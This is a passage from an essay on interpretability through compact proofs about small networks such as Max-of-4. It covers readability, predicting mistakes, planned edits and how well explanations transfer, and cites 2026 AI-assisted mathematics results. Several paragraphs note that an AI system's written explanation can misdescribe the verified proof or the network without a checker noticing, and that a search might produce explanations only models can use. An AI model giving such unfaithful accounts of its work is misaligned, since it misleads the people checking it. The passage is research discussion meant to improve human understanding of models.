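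Deleting unused code shortened the proof only a little, rewriting the argument shortened it a great deal, and small changes to the rewritten version again made little difference. This supports Gross's claim that finding reasonably short proofs is "understanding-complete", meaning that it can't be done without understanding. But most mathematicians don't seem to have gained whatever understanding went into the rewrite. A search for compact proofs might likewise compress a network's behaviour enormously while teaching people almost nothing.

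The two editions also show that the shortest proof isn't the easiest to read. The readable edition has about four times as much code as the compact one, as well as more documentation and a guide for readers. A search rewarded only for finding short proofs would choose the compact edition.

Jay estimates that the compact edition corresponds to fewer than 1,300 pages of ordinary mathematics, using the joke figure of 250,000 pages for the original. With 60,000 pages, the same calculation gives about 310. That figure is probably too low, because Rubinstein's unfinished guide already has 265 pages and the rewritten code may be denser than the original.

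### Translating proofs into prose

Other AI-assisted results were easier to understand, partly because people worked on the writing before publishing. In September 2026, Alpöge and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster released a proof that some equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Tao (2026) wrote that they had spent several weeks reworking the AI's arguments into an acceptable form, and that Buckmaster had explained some of the key ideas over the phone. Tao noted that mathematicians at least have a human author to ask about the Riemann hypothesis, too. If a search were fully automatic, there would be no human author to explain the proof.

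People can sometimes use a proof quickly when it is readable. In May 2026, OpenAI published a counterexample to the unit distance conjecture, a geometry problem open since 1946. A week later, human researchers adapted its main technique to disprove another major conjecture, according to The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings*.

A readable account of a proof can also misdescribe it. Torres describes an October 2026 paper in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that OpenAI's written Navier–Stokes proof didn't match its Lean proof. Lean had checked the formal argument, which may not have been the one people were reading.

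This makes Gross's translation problem harder than it sounds. A language model's explanation of a compact proof could be clear but have little to do with how the network works, and the proof checker would not detect this. One remedy is to translate in both directions, by giving a second model only the prose explanation and having it rebuild the ideal. If the rebuilt ideal gave the same bound as the original, the prose must have contained the essential information. This would test whether the explanation is complete, but not whether a person could follow it.

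### Predicting mistakes

A person who understands a network should be able to predict when it will make mistakes. Gao and colleagues used their explanation of how a model closes brackets to predict correctly that it would fail on very long lists.

Max-of-4 shows how demanding the test can be. The average network gets about 13,000 of the 16,777,216 inputs wrong. The usual explanation, that copying fails for roughly the six smallest numbers, accounts for at most about a tenth of these mistakes, because only 6⁴ = 1,296 inputs consist entirely of those numbers. Many of the others probably occur when several numbers are close together and the network divides its attention between them.

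The cubic proof shows that the network is right on about 95% of inputs, so every mistake must be among the remaining 840,000. Only about one in 60 of those is a mistake, and the proof doesn't show which ones. A reader who could pick out mistakes at a much higher rate than one in 60 would know something that isn't in the proof.

### Making a planned change

Another test is whether people can predict the result of a deliberate change to the network. Researchers already make such changes by disabling attention heads or adding features to a model's activations, but they usually find the effect by trial and error instead of deriving it from an explanation.

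Max-of-4 would allow a stricter version. If attention rises with the size of the number, reversing the sign of the main attention pattern should make the network attend to the smallest number and copy it. Copying fails for the six smallest numbers, so the edited network should find the minimum only when it is at least 6. All four numbers are at least 6 in (58/64)⁴, or about 67%, of inputs, so the explanation predicts roughly that accuracy on the new task. Brute force could check this in about a minute. An accuracy of 20% would show that the explanation was missing something important.

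Building a new network that does the task is weaker evidence. ARC's hand-built network for finding the second-largest of ten numbers was more accurate than the trained one, but its builders still couldn't explain most of the trained network's neurons.

### Applying the explanation elsewhere

The proof strategies for Max-of-4 also gave useful bounds for all the training seeds and for longer sequences, which is modest evidence that the explanation transfers. Gross reports that the idea behind the modular-addition proof carried over to permutations. This is better evidence of understanding, because people had to recognise the same idea in a different task.

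Gross hopes that the idea will extend to language models. He thinks the symmetry has two simple parts: some differences between inputs don't matter, and the network treats what remains the same way. If a model handles synonyms such as "big" and "large" alike, one argument could cover both. This is still a hope, because when Gross spoke to Filan, four weeks into the crosscoder project, the team had not yet studied how the features interact.

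People found the explanations in all these network tests, so none of the tests shows whether anyone can learn from a machine-found proof. To test this, one group could study the explanation from such a proof while another spent the same amount of time experimenting with the network. Both groups would then predict the network's mistakes and the effects of planned changes to it. If the group with the explanation did no better, the explanation would have added little. Giving some readers an explanation with a deliberate error would show whether they were checking it or merely finding it plausible.

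Language models could take the same test in place of human readers, which would make it practical for a search to use the results as part of its score. The search might then produce explanations that only other models can use. Such explanations would suit ARC's purposes, but anyone who wanted people to learn from the proofs would still have to test people.
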